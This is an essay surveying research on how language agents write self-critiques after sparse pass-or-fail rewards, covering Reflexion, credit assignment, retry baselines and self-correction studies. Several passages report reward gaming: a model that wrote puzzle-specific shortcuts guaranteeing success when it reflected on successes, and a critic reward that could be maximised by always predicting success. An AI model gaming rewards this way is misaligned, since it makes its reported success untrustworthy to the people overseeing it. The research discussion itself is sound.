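# Sparse reward and the reliability of self-critique in language agents

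## How an agent turns a pass or fail into written feedback

A language agent is a language model that acts in an environment over many steps. At each step it reads an observation, such as a web page or the output of a program, and chooses an action, such as a click or a command. The full record of one attempt is a trajectory, which Luo, Tian and colleagues (2026) write in *From Storage to Experience* as a sequence of observation–action pairs, (o₁, a₁) to (o_T, a_T). When the attempt ends, the environment returns an outcome signal, often only "pass" or "fail".

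Since 2023, researchers have built agents that try to learn from a pass or fail result by writing about it. After a failure, the agent describes what went wrong and what to change. This self-critique, which many papers call a "reflection", guides what the agent does afterwards. Researchers disagree about how far to trust an account based on so little evidence.

### The loop in Reflexion

*Reflexion* (Shinn, Berman and colleagues, 2023) divides the work among three components. An actor, which is a prompted language model, chooses the actions. An evaluator scores the finished trajectory. A self-reflection model, also a language model, turns the trajectory and its score into advice. The agent keeps the current trajectory as short-term memory and past reflections as long-term memory.

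The actor first produces a trajectory, τ₀, which the evaluator reduces to a score, r₀. The self-reflection model uses both, together with any reflections already in memory, to write a new reflection, a short summary that goes into long-term memory. The environment then resets, and the actor tries the same task again with the summary in its prompt. This repeats until the evaluator accepts a trajectory or the trials run out. Memory usually holds between one and three reflections, so older ones drop out. The model's weights never change, so everything the agent has learned is in those few paragraphs of text. Shinn and colleagues reported large gains over agents that simply retried.

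The evaluator can be crude or wrong. For programming tasks, the agent writes its own unit tests and treats the results as the outcome. A badly written test can fail a correct program, and the agent then explains a failure that didn't occur. Tests can also pass an incorrect program, which stops the loop too soon. On MBPP, a set of short Python problems, about 16% of the programs that passed the agent's own tests were wrong.

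The agent got even less feedback in household tasks. *ALFWorld* (Shridhar, Yuan and colleagues, 2020) is a text simulation of rooms in which an agent must, for example, heat an object and put it somewhere. It has six types of task and a test set of 134 tasks in rooms absent from training. When an action fails, the environment returns the words "Nothing happens" without giving a reason. Since the environment signals only whether the task is complete, Shinn and colleagues added their own rule for deciding when an attempt had gone wrong. The agent should stop and reflect if it kept repeating an action and getting the same response, or if it had taken more than 30 actions. An attempt may therefore count as a failure simply because it took too many actions.

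In one printed example, the agent must examine a mug with a desk lamp. After searching some drawers, it reaches desk 1, where the observation lists both a mug and a lamp. It picks up the mug, then goes looking for a lamp. At desk 2, where the observation lists no lamp, it writes that it has found one and twice tries to switch it on. Nothing happens, and the trial fails. In its reflection, the agent attributes the failure to looking for the mug before the lamp. It also notes that the lamp was on desk 1 and plans to go there. The second trial succeeds.

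Shinn and colleagues accept the agent's diagnosis that it failed because it took the mug before turning on the lamp. The second trajectory does not support this, because the agent follows the same order and succeeds. The difference is that it stays at the right desk. The reflection contained a mistaken explanation and a correct, useful fact, and both were rewarded when the agent succeeded.

### Sparse rewards and the problem of credit

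A reward is sparse when it is zero almost everywhere and arrives only at the end of an attempt. It is delayed when it comes long after the decisions that earned it. The two usually go together, but a delayed reward need not be a bare pass or fail. Yao, Chen and colleagues (2022), in *WebShop*, simulated an online shop with 1.18 million products and 12,087 written shopping instructions. The agent receives a score between 0 and 1, and receives it only on clicking "Buy":

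score = type match × (attributes met + options met + price met) / (attributes asked + options asked + 1)

"Price met" counts as 1 or 0, and the type match lowers the score for a clearly different kind of product. One sample instruction asks for a black-and-blue sneaker that suits rain and has puffy soles, for under 90 dollars. The instruction contains two attributes, one option and a price limit, so a shoe that is right in everything but colour scores 0.75. From that score, the agent can infer that it missed one of four requirements, but not which one, let alone which click caused the mistake.

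Working out which steps caused the outcome is called the credit assignment problem. It is much older than language models, and Shinn and colleagues give it as the reason useful reflections are hard to write. The problem gets harder as tasks get longer. Zhang (2026), in *From Reasoning to Agentic*, a survey of 69 papers on credit assignment, says a typical attempt takes 5 to 20 turns in ALFWorld or WebShop and 20 to more than 100 in SWE-bench, a test of software repair. If training applies the final result equally to every step, a wrong tool call at turn 3 gets the same penalty as each of the dozens of correct actions after it. *From Outcomes to Steps* (2026) still describes turning final outcomes into reliable credit for single actions as a central challenge, especially for decisions far from the end.

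What would correct credit look like? Zhang's definition is experimental. Restore the exact situation before the step, run the attempt onward once with the action the agent took and once with an alternative, keep everything else the same, and repeat. The credit of the action is the difference between the average outcomes:

credit = E[outcome | action taken] − E[outcome | alternative]

Zhang proves that an agent's log may not show even whether an action helped or hurt. Suppose a hidden coin toss determines whether the agent takes action A or B, and every attempt succeeds. It could be that A always works, while B would have failed whenever the agent took A. It could also be the reverse. The logs would be identical, but always choosing A instead of B would raise the success rate from 50% to 100% in the first case and lower it from 100% to 50% in the second. Real logs usually contain more information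 than this, but hidden state is common. For example, an agent sees the results of a database query but not the database itself. Zhang adds that an action that looks bad in hindsight may have been the best choice given the information available, or sensible exploration. A critic who knows only that the attempt failed can easily call either one a mistake.

### What one bit can and cannot settle

The shortage can be put in numbers. Suppose an attempt took 30 steps, exactly one of them was at fault, and before looking any further each is equally likely to be the culprit. Naming it takes log₂ 30, or about 4.9 bits, where a bit is the answer to one evenly balanced yes-or-no question. A pass or fail carries at most one bit. How much it carries on average depends on the chance of passing, p, by the formula for binary entropy, which the essay *bits per sample* applies to reinforcement learning (training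 a model's weights by reward):

H(p) = −p log₂ p − (1 − p) log₂(1 − p)

A pass-or-fail result gives an agent one bit of information on average when the pass rate is 50%. This falls to 0.47 bits at 10% and 0.08 bits at 1%, because an agent that nearly always fails learns little from another failure. In principle, five pass-or-fail experiments could find the faulty step among up to 32 suspects by halving the list each time, but an agent that has made only one failed attempt has not run those experiments.

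The same arithmetic figures in a dispute about how much reinforcement learning can teach. Oxford Martin AIGI's *The Extreme Inefficiency of RL for Frontier Models* (2025) points out that a model may generate ten thousand or a million tokens (the word fragments it reads and writes) to receive less than one bit of information. *LoRA Without Regret*, from the AI lab Thinking Machines, reports experiments consistent with this. It estimates that training on about 10,000 mathematics problems, with 32 attempts at each, provided at most 320,000 bits. In such training, a small add-on to the model with 3 million adjustable numbers learned as well as the full network did.

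Yet the training works, sometimes within ten update steps. The blog post *How Can LLM RL Work Despite Information Theoretic Inefficiency* (2026) argues that this is because the few bits in the reward all concern success at the task, whereas most of what a model learns from predicting text is irrelevant to it. This is a persuasive defence of reinforcement learning, and both essays on the inefficiency accept much of it. It is less useful for an agent that writes critiques, because the agent has to name a cause in words, often after a single failure, while training can average over thousands of outcomes without anyone having to say which step mattered.

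### Where the rest of the critique comes from

The agent fills in what the pass or fail leaves out, using the trajectory and its own assumptions. The trajectory is real evidence. If the observations rule out all but four of the 30 steps as the cause of the failure, only two bits of uncertainty remain, and an explicit error message may remove those too. *bits per sample* offers an encouraging example from human learning, in which an entrepreneur whose company fails learns very little from the failure itself and a great deal from what she saw along the way. Self-critique tries to help agents learn from their observations in the same way.

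An agent can also close the gap with assumptions, whether or not they are sound. If it assigns a 90% probability to one step being at fault and spreads the rest evenly over the other 29, it has just under one bit of uncertainty left, even if the 90% rests on a misreading. Readers of the finished feedback can't tell which sentences came from the log and which from a hunch. Luo and colleagues make a related distinction between introspective reflection, which relies on the model's internal knowledge, and environmental reflection, which bases the critique on external signals.

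*Language Models Can Learn from Verbal Feedback Without Scalar Rewards* (2025) makes a common argument for written feedback, that a single number holds far less information than a comment such as "the code can be more efficient". This is true when the comment comes from a user who knows something the agent does not, but an agent critiquing itself has no such source. Shinn and colleagues speak of "amplifying" a binary signal into language, but the extra words can draw only on the trajectory and on what the model already believed.

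### Where a critique can act

In Reflexion, a critique affects the next attempt at the same task, so an error in it does not spread far. The retry also partly tests the advice, though the mug and lamp example shows that this test can be weak.

An agent can also store a critique as a lesson, which is a rule, summary or skill that it reads when it faces other tasks. A collection of such lessons placed in the prompt is called a playbook. Luo and colleagues use "experience" only for this kind of memory, in which the agent compresses many similar trajectories into a much shorter set of general rules. Stored lessons are reusable, but Du (2026) notes in *Memory for Autonomous LLM Agents* that the agent can over-generalise, blindly applying a lesson from one setting in another.

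The remaining option is to train the feedback into the model's weights. In *LANPO* (2025), the model's reflections on past trajectories guide what it tries next during training, and numerical rewards determine which of the results to reinforce. *Self-Credit* (2026) uses the model's judgement more directly. When the agent condenses a long attempt into a summary, it cites the turns it considers critical. The method compares the cited actions across successful and failed attempts at the same prompt, then strengthens the training signal on the cited turns. Judgements are hard to find or remove once they are in the weights, which Du gives as a reason why most deployed agents keep their memory in stores that people can inspect.

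### A single error and a compounding one

A bad critique may only waste an attempt. The agent follows the advice, fails again, and writes something better, or the advice drops out of memory after a few rounds. Errors compound when a bad critique changes the evidence the agent uses to write its next one. Du describes the underlying loop, in which the agent's decisions determine what goes into memory, which then shapes its later decisions.

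Du gives the hypothetical example of an agent that wrongly concludes that a certain programming interface always returns errors with a certain parameter. The agent stops making that call, so its later trajectories contain no successful calls that could overturn the belief. In a stronger form, called error reproduction, a wrong lesson shapes new trajectories, and the agent derives the same lesson from them again, now with what looks like fresh support. Asking the agent to cite specific episodes for each lesson lets people audit the lessons, but Du concedes that the cited episodes may be unrepresentative. The example doesn't establish how often errors reinforce themselves this way, though Du expects the damage to grow over the agent's lifetime.

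### Other test environments

ALFWorld and WebShop supply much of the evidence on these questions, and five other benchmarks recur beside them.

- AppWorld, as *Position* (2026) describes it, simulates nine everyday apps, among them shopping, music and payments, and sets 750 tasks that an agent solves by writing code against 457 programming interfaces.
- ScienceWorld, by Wang, Jansen and colleagues (2022), in *ScienceWorld*, is a text world for experiments at elementary-school level, such as melting ice or building a circuit, with 30 types of task.
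- HotpotQA is a set of 113,000 questions whose answers require facts from several Wikipedia passages; Shinn and colleagues gave the agent a pass only when its answer matched the reference exactly.
- HumanEval asks for short Python functions from a written description and counts the share that work on the first submission.
- SkillsBench, by Li, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *SkillsBench*, has 87 tasks from eight professional domains with fixed pass-or-fail tests, and compares agents working with and without written skill documents, including, for some agents, documents they wrote themselves.

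## The case that agents can learn from their own critiques

Researchers who favour self-critique point out that ordinary training discards useful information from failed attempts. An attempt at a software task may take dozens of steps and produce error messages and test output, but if it fails, the training process receives only a zero. In *Experiential Reinforcement Learning*, Shi, Chen and colleagues (2026) argue that a model trained on that number has to infer how the failure should change its behaviour, and that this inference is often unstable and needs many samples. A model that first writes down what went wrong can use that critique in its next attempt.

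The waste is easiest to see in GRPO, a form of reinforcement learning that serves as the main baseline in the training studies below. GRPO samples a group of attempts at one task and compares each with the rest:

advantage = (reward − group mean) / group standard deviation

Training compares a group of attempts, making the actions in above-average attempts more likely and those in below-average attempts less likely. If every attempt fails, each one's advantage over the group's average is zero and the model learns nothing, however informative the logs were. In *Shockingly Simple Self-Retrospection Improves Agentic Models Without RL*, Light, Cui and colleagues (2026) set out to learn from such groups. In *RetroAgent*, Zhang, Liu and colleagues (2026) point out that a shopping agent that finds the right item but fails to buy it gets the same zero reward as one that browsed aimlessly.

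Zhang and colleagues also offer a theorem that learning from written lessons never takes more exploration than learning from scalar rewards, up to an error term, and can take less because one explanation may rule out several hypotheses. The theorem assumes that whenever two hypotheses predict different rewards, the lessons contain enough information to distinguish them. A sceptic would mainly dispute this assumption, so the case has to rest on experiments.

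### Reflexion's results in 2023

Using reflections, Shinn and colleagues' agent completed 130 of 134 ALFWorld tasks, a gain of 22 percentage points over 12 learning steps. It gained 20 points on HotpotQA, where the only outcome signal was pass or fail. On HumanEval, where the critic received the results of the agent's own unit tests, GPT-4's score rose from 80% to 91%.

Shinn and colleagues ran two ablations (experiments that remove one component) to test how much the written reflections contribute. On HotpotQA, agents given reflections scored 8 points higher than agents given only their last trajectory in the prompt. The second ablation used 50 of the hardest HumanEval problems, translated into Rust, of which GPT-4 solved 60% unaided. Adding tests without written explanations left the score at 60%. Adding explanations without tests lowered it to 52%, because the agent could not tell when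 its program was right and went on to damage working code. Adding both raised it to 68%. Eight points is only four problems here, but the drop to 52% suggests that a critique needs some outside check to be useful.

The method did not always help. On WebShop, the agent showed no sign of improvement after four trials, and Shinn and colleagues stopped the run. On the MBPP programming problems it scored 77%, below the 80% GPT-4 scored without it. A weaker open model, StarChat-beta, scored 26% on HumanEval with or without reflection.

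### How much plain retrying achieves

An agent that reflects also gets another try, and extra tries alone can greatly raise the share of tasks it solves. If each independent try at a task succeeds with probability 0.2, the chance that at least one of twelve succeeds is 1 − 0.8¹², or 93%. A chart of tasks solved so far would therefore climb from 20% to 93% even if the agent learned nothing. The chart also can't fall, because the loop stops at the first success and counts the task as solved from then on, so even a harmful critique shows up only as a slower climb.

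Real tasks vary in difficulty, so retrying helps less than this. If the agent succeeds 40% of the time on half the tasks and never on the others, its first-try average is again 20%, but twelve tries raise its success rate only to 50%. Researchers can't calculate the retry baseline from the first-try score, so they have to run it.

Shinn and colleagues ran a control on ALFWorld in which the baseline agent reset and tried again without reflecting. This agent stopped improving between the sixth and seventh trials. On HotpotQA, they reported that retrying without reflection never solved a question that had failed the first time, which is surprising for a model that samples its answers at random. On HumanEval, the main comparison is with one program from GPT-4, so it does not control for extra tries.

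*VRL-Bench* (Bai, Miao and colleagues, 2026) uses a stricter test in which every version of the agent shares the same first attempt. If that attempt fails, one version retries with no memory of it while another carries reflections forward, and both have the same number of attempts left. The table gives the share of tasks solved within six attempts (five for HotpotQA). MiniWoB is a set of short computer-control tasks.

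| Task | Model | Plain retry | With reflections |
|---|---|---|---|
| MiniWoB | DeepSeek-V4-Flash | 87.3% | 88.9% |
| MiniWoB | GPT-5.4 nano | 82.5% | 85.9% |
| MiniWoB | GLM-4.7-FlashX | 82.5% | 81.2% |
| WebShop | DeepSeek-V4-Flash | 45% | 51% |
| WebShop | GPT-5.4 nano | 39% | 55% |
| WebShop | GLM-4.7-FlashX | 50% | 46% |
| ALFWorld | GPT-4o-mini | 74.6% | 76.1% |
| HotpotQA | GPT-4o-mini | 50% | 49% |

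GPT-5.4 nano's 16-point gain on WebShop is solid, with a 95% interval of 8 to 25 points, and WebShop is the benchmark where Reflexion first failed. But the gains nearly disappear on the two benchmarks that made Reflexion well known, ALFWorld and HotpotQA. On ALFWorld, the gain fell from 22 points to 1.5. On HotpotQA, plain retrying recovered 14 questions that had failed the first time, compared with none in the original experiment. The models differ, so this is not an exact replication, but it weakens the 2023 figures as evidence for reflection.

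Although the overall difference on ALFWorld was small, reflection solved 15 tasks that plain retrying missed, and plain retrying solved 13 that reflection missed. The best result, 81.3%, came from writing reflections after every failure but hiding them from the agent a quarter of the time. Bai and colleagues then had the model list several possible strategies after each failure and divide its remaining attempts among them. This beat plain retrying in all six MiniWoB and WebShop settings, by 1.6 to 17 points, though for GLM-4.7-FlashX the intervals include zero. The failed attempts evidently contained useful information, and the agent made better use of it when it did not base every remaining attempt on one explanation of the failure.

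Other equal-attempt comparisons favour reflection more clearly. *DecompGym* (2026) tests agents on designing algorithms that break up large optimisation problems. After the same 119 failed first attempts, one retry with reflection solved 94, and one fresh attempt solved 67. With ten attempts allowed, the totals were 970 and 963 out of 972, so reflection mainly reduced the number of attempts needed. The critic had a lot of information because it read a judge's reasons for rejecting the solution, and the agent also saw its previous program. The benefit also depended on the model. Within three attempts, Claude Sonnet 5 solved 78 of 81 problems with reflection and 61 without, while GPT-6 Luna solved 75 with it and 76 without.

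On harder tasks, the advantage can grow with further tries. In *RMSWeb* (2026), agents retried more than 1,500 web tasks that they had failed, with guidance from a teacher. By the fifth round, they had succeeded twice on 33.6% of the tasks with reflection, compared with 20.9% without. *Don't Forget What You Just Learned* (2026) describes an agent that trains a small add-on to its weights from its own reflections. In three domains, it was more accurate than simple retrying with a similar or smaller number of attempts. The number of attempts doesn't include the computation used to write the reflections and train the add-on.

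Comparing methods by number of attempts favours reflection, because it ignores the tokens used for critiques. In *Sample More, Reflect Less*, Mirzaei (2026) compared seven methods with a simple baseline given the same number of generated tokens. The baseline answers a maths question several times and keeps the most common answer. None of the seven methods reliably beat it in 36 comparisons. With a 7-billion-parameter model, two methods that rewrite their own answers, one of them a version of Reflexion forced to retry, scored 3.6 to 10.1 points below the baseline. Reflexion as published had no effect on the smallest model, which judged all its answers correct and so never retried. For small code models, *Try Again, Don't Look Back* (2026) reports that reflection scored 6.1 points below fresh attempts at 1.5 billion parameters. At 7 billion, it matched them but used 2.5 times as many output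 tokens.

In contrast, the older *Re-ReST* (2024) found that a vote among three attempts and three reflection-based revisions beat a vote among six attempts, although its reflecting model had been trained to reflect. Mirzaei's experiments also leave out what defenders of self-critique care about most, which is new information to reflect on. His models received neither an outcome signal nor observations from an environment.

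### Reinforcing what a reflection achieved

The main scores in the three 2026 training studies come from single attempts by the finished model, so repeated attempts at test time can't raise them. Extra tries can still help during training, which means the baseline needs a comparable training budget.

Shi and colleagues train a model in five steps:

1. The model attempts a task, and the environment returns text feedback and a reward.
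2. If the attempt fell short, the same model writes a reflection. It sees the task, the attempt, the feedback, the reward and a memory of earlier reflections that worked.
3. The model makes a second attempt with the reflection in its prompt.
4. Reinforcement learning rewards each attempt by its own outcome, and the reflection by the outcome of the second attempt.
5. The model learns to reproduce successful second attempts from the task alone, so that it no longer needs the reflection.

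In an early version, the model also reflected on its successes. It began to write shortcuts that guaranteed success on the current puzzle but taught it nothing useful for the next, so Shi and colleagues restricted reflection to failures.

Two of their three tests are grid puzzles. In FrozenLake, the agent crosses a grid without falling into a hole, and in Sokoban it pushes a box onto a target. The agent gets no rules and has to work out what the letters on the grid stand for. The reward is sparse, but the critic also gets the whole grid at every step, along with a sentence of feedback, such as that the agent did not move and probably hit a wall.

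The GRPO baseline made ten attempts per task, and the new method made roughly half as many at each of its two stages. The ablation kept the second attempt but replaced the reflection with the raw record of the first attempt and a general instruction to do better.

| Model and task | GRPO | Second attempt, no reflection | Full method |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-4B, FrozenLake | 0.86 | 0.60 | 0.94 |
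| Qwen3-4B, HotpotQA | 0.45 | 0.48 | 0.56 |
| Qwen3-4B, Sokoban | 0.06 | 0.59 | 0.87 |
| Olmo-3-7B, FrozenLake | 0.39 | 0.54 | 0.66 |
| Olmo-3-7B, HotpotQA | 0.47 | 0.46 | 0.50 |
| Olmo-3-7B, Sokoban | 0.04 | 0.06 | 0.20 |

The headline gains of "up to 81%" and "up to 11%" are the Qwen results on Sokoban and HotpotQA, in percentage points. In the ablation, a second attempt with no reflection accounted for 53 of the 81 points on Sokoban, and reflection added the other 28. On HotpotQA, the second attempt accounted for 3 of the 11 points and reflection added 8. Removing the reflection lowered the score in all six rows, which is some of the best evidence that the written critique itself helps. However, the evidence comes from small models and, for the puzzles, from 100 test layouts that can each be solved in a short sequence of moves.

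### Training on the explanation alone

Light and colleagues trained a model only on its own explanations. The agent attempts a software repair, then writes four short retrospections. Each describes a decision that mattered, the evidence for or against it, a correction if one is needed, and when the lesson would apply. The model is trained to predict the words of these retrospections. It is never trained to imitate its actions or rewarded for them. The agent sees no retrospections when it works on later tasks, so any benefit has to come from the changed weights.

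The critic receives the task, a shortened record of the attempt, the final code change and the test results. With Qwen3.5-4B, which starts at 44.2% on the 500 tasks of SWE-bench Verified, this training reached 49.2% (246 tasks) after 20 updates, and GRPO reached 48.0% (240 tasks) after 40. Each score has a standard error of about 2.2 points, so the lead is weak evidence of a real difference. The time saving is harder to dismiss, because this training reached 49.0% after ten updates and 1.3 hours, while GRPO took 8.3 hours to reach 48.0%. On the harder SWE-bench Pro, the model solved 212 of 731 tasks (29.0%) with this training and 185 (25.3%) with GRPO, though the abstract gives the first percentage as 26.8%.

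The control closest to an ablation trains the model on its own attempts, good and bad, instead of on the explanations. It scored 47.0%, so more than half of the five-point gain may come from training on any text the model produced about these tasks. The method of Shi and colleagues made large gains on grid puzzles, but it scored only 45.6% when Light and colleagues adapted it to software repair.

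Three further results suggest that the content of the explanations matters:

- When Light and colleagues asked for retrospections on how to solve the task faster, later attempts used 11.7% fewer tokens, with no reward for brevity. The solve rate in the same batches was somewhat lower, at 58.4% against 61.6%.
- GPT-6 Astra labelled the steps of old trajectories as correct or incorrect. After ten updates, training on retrospections had made 32% of the correct steps more likely and 21% of the incorrect ones. GRPO raised both at about the same rate, 44% and 45%.
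- Hiding the final test verdict from the critic made no difference, and the model again solved 246 tasks. The record still contained the tests that the agent had run for itself, which is just what one would expect if most of the useful evidence lies in the trajectory.

The study also covers tasks on which the model failed all of its first 64 attempts. After 40 updates on a single task, its success rate was 1.75% for one such task and 3.29% for another. These results may not reflect learning, because a model with a true success rate of 1.75% would fail 64 times in a row about a third of the time, and one with a rate of 3.29% would do so about one time in eight. A third task provides stronger evidence, since the success rate rose from 2 in 64 to 12% over more than a thousand recent attempts.

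### Rewarding accurate self-assessment

Zhang and colleagues try to train the critic as well as the agent. After each attempt, the model estimates how much of the task it completed, predicts whether it succeeded, and writes a lesson to a memory it can consult on similar tasks. The model gets a bonus for the amount by which its estimate exceeds the best average success rate so far on that task. Half of the training attempts run without stored lessons, so the agent keeps exploring on its own.

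In one version, the critic is told the outcome and can compare the attempt with an earlier one that ended differently. In the other, it sees only the attempt, has to predict the outcome, and receives a reward for getting it right:

reflection reward = task reward × (1 if the prediction was correct, otherwise 0)

This reward has two weaknesses. If a failed attempt earns a task reward of zero, the critic gets no reward for correctly predicting failure, and it could get the maximum reward by always predicting success. The reward also depends only on the prediction, but training applies it to every word of the reflection, so a mistaken lesson is reinforced as much as a sound one if the accompanying prediction was right. Zhang and colleagues report that the trained critic stayed accurate as the agent improved, while the untrained critic got worse. A critic that always predicted success would also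 become more accurate as successes became more common.

The reflection reward still helped, raising the success rate on WebShop from 75.8% with the reward switched off to 82.3% at full weight. Plain GRPO scored 66.9%, but half of the 15-point gap came from a change unrelated to critiques. Changing how GRPO adds up rewards over an attempt raised its score to 74.7% by itself. Adding the bonus for self-assessed progress then raised the score to 79.7%, while adding a bonus based on the real outcome instead raised it only to 75.0%. These scores are averages over three runs, and most vary by two or three points. The effect of stored lessons depended on how the agent retrieved them. When it retrieved lessons from the most similar tasks, its score fell to 70.1%. The score rose to 78.6% only with a retrieval rule that also tracked which lessons had preceded success and made room for rarely used ones.

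Retrying closes most of the gap here too. With three tries at each WebShop task, the plain GRPO model solved 97.1% and the full method solved 99.0%. Three independent tries, each with a 66.9% chance of success, would give 96.4%. Training on critiques improved the first try, which matters when the agent can buy only once.

### What the position needs to be true

Critiques have to be right often enough to beat a fresh start. Suppose a plain retry succeeds with probability p, a retry guided by a correct critique with probability a, and one guided by a wrong critique with probability b, where b is below p because the agent spends its attempt on bad advice. If a share q of critiques is correct, reflection wins when

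q > (p − b) / (a − b)

With p = 0.2, a = 0.5 and b = 0.05, at least one critique in three has to be correct for reflection to match plain retrying. This threshold rises as plain retrying improves, which may be why some models in these experiments gain nothing from reflection.

There is some evidence on q. GPT-4o, used as a judge, flagged invented content in 8.8% of the lessons that RetroAgent's untrained critic drew from single failed attempts, and in 3.8% when the critic could compare two attempts. Both rates are low, but a lesson with no invented content can still attribute the failure to the wrong step.

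The position also requires a later outcome that filters out wrong critiques. Shi and colleagues reward a reflection and store it in memory only if the second attempt does well. How well this filter works depends on how much harm a wrong critique does. In the example above, with one critique in three correct, 83% of those that pass the filter are correct. If a wrong critique is useless but harmless, so that the agent still succeeds 20% of the time, the figure drops to 56%, because many of the successes would have happened anyway. Light and colleagues use no filter and train on every explanation, true or false. They say the next challenge is learning which interpretations should be trained into the weights, so that agents do not reinforce plausible mistakes.

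## The case that a failing agent misreads its own failure

Sceptics doubt that agents' critiques are correct often enough to work better than starting over without them. Some argue that the critic is usually the same model as the actor, so whatever misled the agent during the attempt will probably mislead it again when it looks back. Others accept that a model can criticise its own work, but think a bare pass or fail gives it too little information.

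The stronger claim is that an agent has the same blind spots when it critiques its work as when it did the work. Dong, Yang and colleagues (2026) argue in *Agent-Reflex* that in methods such as Reflexion, the critique comes from the model that failed, so the critique rarely contradicts a tool result that is well formed but wrong. Suppose a stock database returns last week's figures in the usual format, and the agent places an order that fails. When the agent rereads the log, the figures still look normal, so it will probably blame some other step or propose much the same plan in new words.

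The two explanations call for different remedies. If the problem is the critic, a different critic should write the critique. *Training Language Model to Critique for Better Refinement* (2025) describes a separate model trained to write critiques that improve another model's revisions. If the problem is the evidence, the same model can keep critiquing its own work, as long as it gets more information about what failed, such as the results of individual tests. A separate critic that sees only the word "fail" still has to guess at the cause, and better evidence doesn't help a critic that misreads it.

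Dong and colleagues apply both remedies at once. Nine models from five families attempt the same tasks with errors injected into the tools' responses. An analyser model compares successful attempts with failed ones and writes 1,170 recovery rules, which the researchers use to train an 8-billion-parameter model. The trained model beats other methods of its size on tool-use benchmarks, but because the remedies were combined, this result doesn't show whether the original critic lacked an outside view or better evidence. *Cognitive Mapping of Learning by Thinking Mechanisms in Large Language Models* (Han, Zhang and Yang, 2026) also lists the two causes separately, but it is theoretical and reports no new experiments.

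Outside input can also do harm. In *Correction and Corruption*, Reitich (2026) gave one small model another model's worked solutions to 500 arithmetic problems. Mistral's solutions lowered Llama 3.2's accuracy from 83.8% to 67.4%, while Llama's solutions raised Mistral's accuracy from 34.6% to 85.2%. In a programming test, revision broke 28 of 357 working programs without material from another model and 100 with it. Although neither experiment used critiques, the results suggest that an outside critic helps only if it has information the agent lacks.

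### The 2023 finding

Much of the doubt about self-critique goes back to *Large Language Models Cannot Self-Correct Reasoning Yet* (Huang, Chen and colleagues, 2023). GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 answered questions from sets including GSM8K (school maths problems) and CommonSenseQA (multiple-choice questions), then reviewed their answers for problems and answered again, for up to two rounds. In another version, the researchers stopped the process as soon as an answer matched the answer key, so a model could not replace a correct answer with a wrong one.

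| Model and task | First answer | After two rounds, no answer key | With answer key |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5, GSM8K | 75.9% | 74.7% | 84.3% |
| GPT-3.5, CommonSenseQA | 75.8% | 41.8% | 89.7% |
| GPT-3.5, HotpotQA | 26.0% | 25.0% | 29.0% |
| GPT-4, GSM8K | 95.5% | 89.0% | 97.5% |
| GPT-4, CommonSenseQA | 82.0% | 80.0% | 85.5% |
| GPT-4, HotpotQA | 49.0% | 43.0% | 59.0% |

Without the answer key, accuracy fell in all six rows. Huang and colleagues conclude that the models could not properly judge whether their own reasoning was correct. On CommonSenseQA, the wrong options often seem relevant, and the instruction to look for problems may have led GPT-3.5 to switch answers.

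They also object that Reflexion's gains depended on an answer key. This is fair for HotpotQA, where an attempt passed if it matched the reference answer. The objection is weaker for an agent that can observe that a program crashed or a purchase did not go through. That agent's situation is closer to the one in the last column of the table, where every score rose.

However, that column could rise even if the critique never found the mistake. CommonSenseQA gives five options per question, so a model that guessed at random among the options it had not tried would fix half of its wrong answers in two rounds. GPT-3.5 fixed 57% of its wrong answers and GPT-4 fixed 19%. The comparison is rough because a model asked to review its answer may not infer that the answer was wrong.

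*Reflection or Re-Generation?* (2026) reports a cleaner test, in which models revised their multiple-choice answers with guidance from the answer key. Two models corrected about 17% of their wrong answers and another corrected 37%. Random guessing among the remaining options would correct 33%. If thin evidence were the only problem, a model would score at about chance. Scores well below chance suggest that a model returned to its original answer or preferred another wrong one, as the argument from shared blind spots predicts.

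### What has changed since 2023

A 2024 survey, *When Can LLMs Actually Correct Their Own Mistakes?*, still found no successful self-correction on general tasks when the feedback came from a prompted model. It found success on tasks with reliable outside feedback, on a few tasks unusually well suited to self-correction, and after large-scale fine-tuning.

Newer models do better even without outside feedback. Stav, Berlowitz and colleagues (2026), in *When Does Intrinsic Self-Correction Help?*, tested five of them, and the pooled results improved on every benchmark. The most consistent gains came on SAT problems, where self-correction removed an average of 66% of the errors. These problems ask for true-or-false values that satisfy a logical formula, and a solution is hard to find but easy to check. On the multiple-choice part of BBEH, a set of difficult reasoning tasks, Mistral Large and Claude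 Haiku 4.5 got slightly worse. This favours the weaker version of the sceptics' case, because the same models criticised themselves well when they had a way to check their answers.

Revising their own answers still often makes models less accurate, at least among open models. In *When Should LLMs Trust Their Own Revisions?*, Tianzhu Zhang (2026) tested 29 open-weight models on three benchmarks. Revision lowered accuracy in 39 of 82 combinations of model and task, including 20 of 28 on BoolQ, a set of yes-or-no questions.

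Reasoning models, which write out long working before they answer, also seem to make better use of outside feedback. In *Unlocking LLM Code Correction with Iterative Feedback Loops* (2026), DeepSeek-R1 and o4-mini kept solving more programming problems over several rounds of error messages, while DeepSeek-V3 and GPT-4.1-mini often levelled off after one or two. The totals are cumulative, so some of the rise comes from extra tries.

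*Self-Correction Bench* (2025) reports that models missed, on average, 64.5% of the errors in their own output that they caught when the same errors appeared to come from elsewhere. *The Self-Correction Illusion* (2026) attributes this "blind spot" to training that rewards models much more for responding to messages from users and tools than for challenging their own earlier thoughts. When told to audit their reasoning, models tended to recompute the answer without identifying the faulty claim. They were more likely to reject the claim when it was relabelled as an outside message.

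If this explanation is right, the same model may be an adequate critic of its own trajectory when the trajectory is presented as someone else's work. Reflexion already does part of this by passing the trajectory to a separate model call. Relabelling can't help when the model can't know that a claim is false, as with last week's stock figures.

The errors that strong models still make may be harder to correct. In *Decomposing LLM Self-Correction*, Yin Li classified 62% of GPT-3.5's errors as calculation mistakes, compared with 22% of DeepSeek's. More of DeepSeek's errors were in its logic or how it set up the problem, and it corrected a smaller share of its errors. Li also found that hints about the error's location hurt the performance of every model tested, which counts against the view that critics only need better evidence.

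### A model with two rates

A simple model combines these gains and losses. Suppose each round of self-critique repairs a fraction r of the wrong answers and spoils a fraction h of the right ones. If accuracy is now a, after the next round it will be

a′ = a(1 − h) + (1 − a)r

Accuracy stops changing when the repairs balance the losses, so that (1 − a)r = ah. Solving for a gives the limit:

a* = r / (r + h)

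Each round multiplies the distance from this limit by 1 − r − h, so the starting accuracy does not affect where the agent ends up. With r = 0.2 and h = 0.05, the limit is 80%. An agent that starts at 50% rises to 57.5% after one round and 63.1% after two, but one that starts at 90% falls to 87.5% after one round. With r = 0.05 and h = 0.10, the limit is 33%, and the agent that starts at 50% falls to 47.5% after one round.

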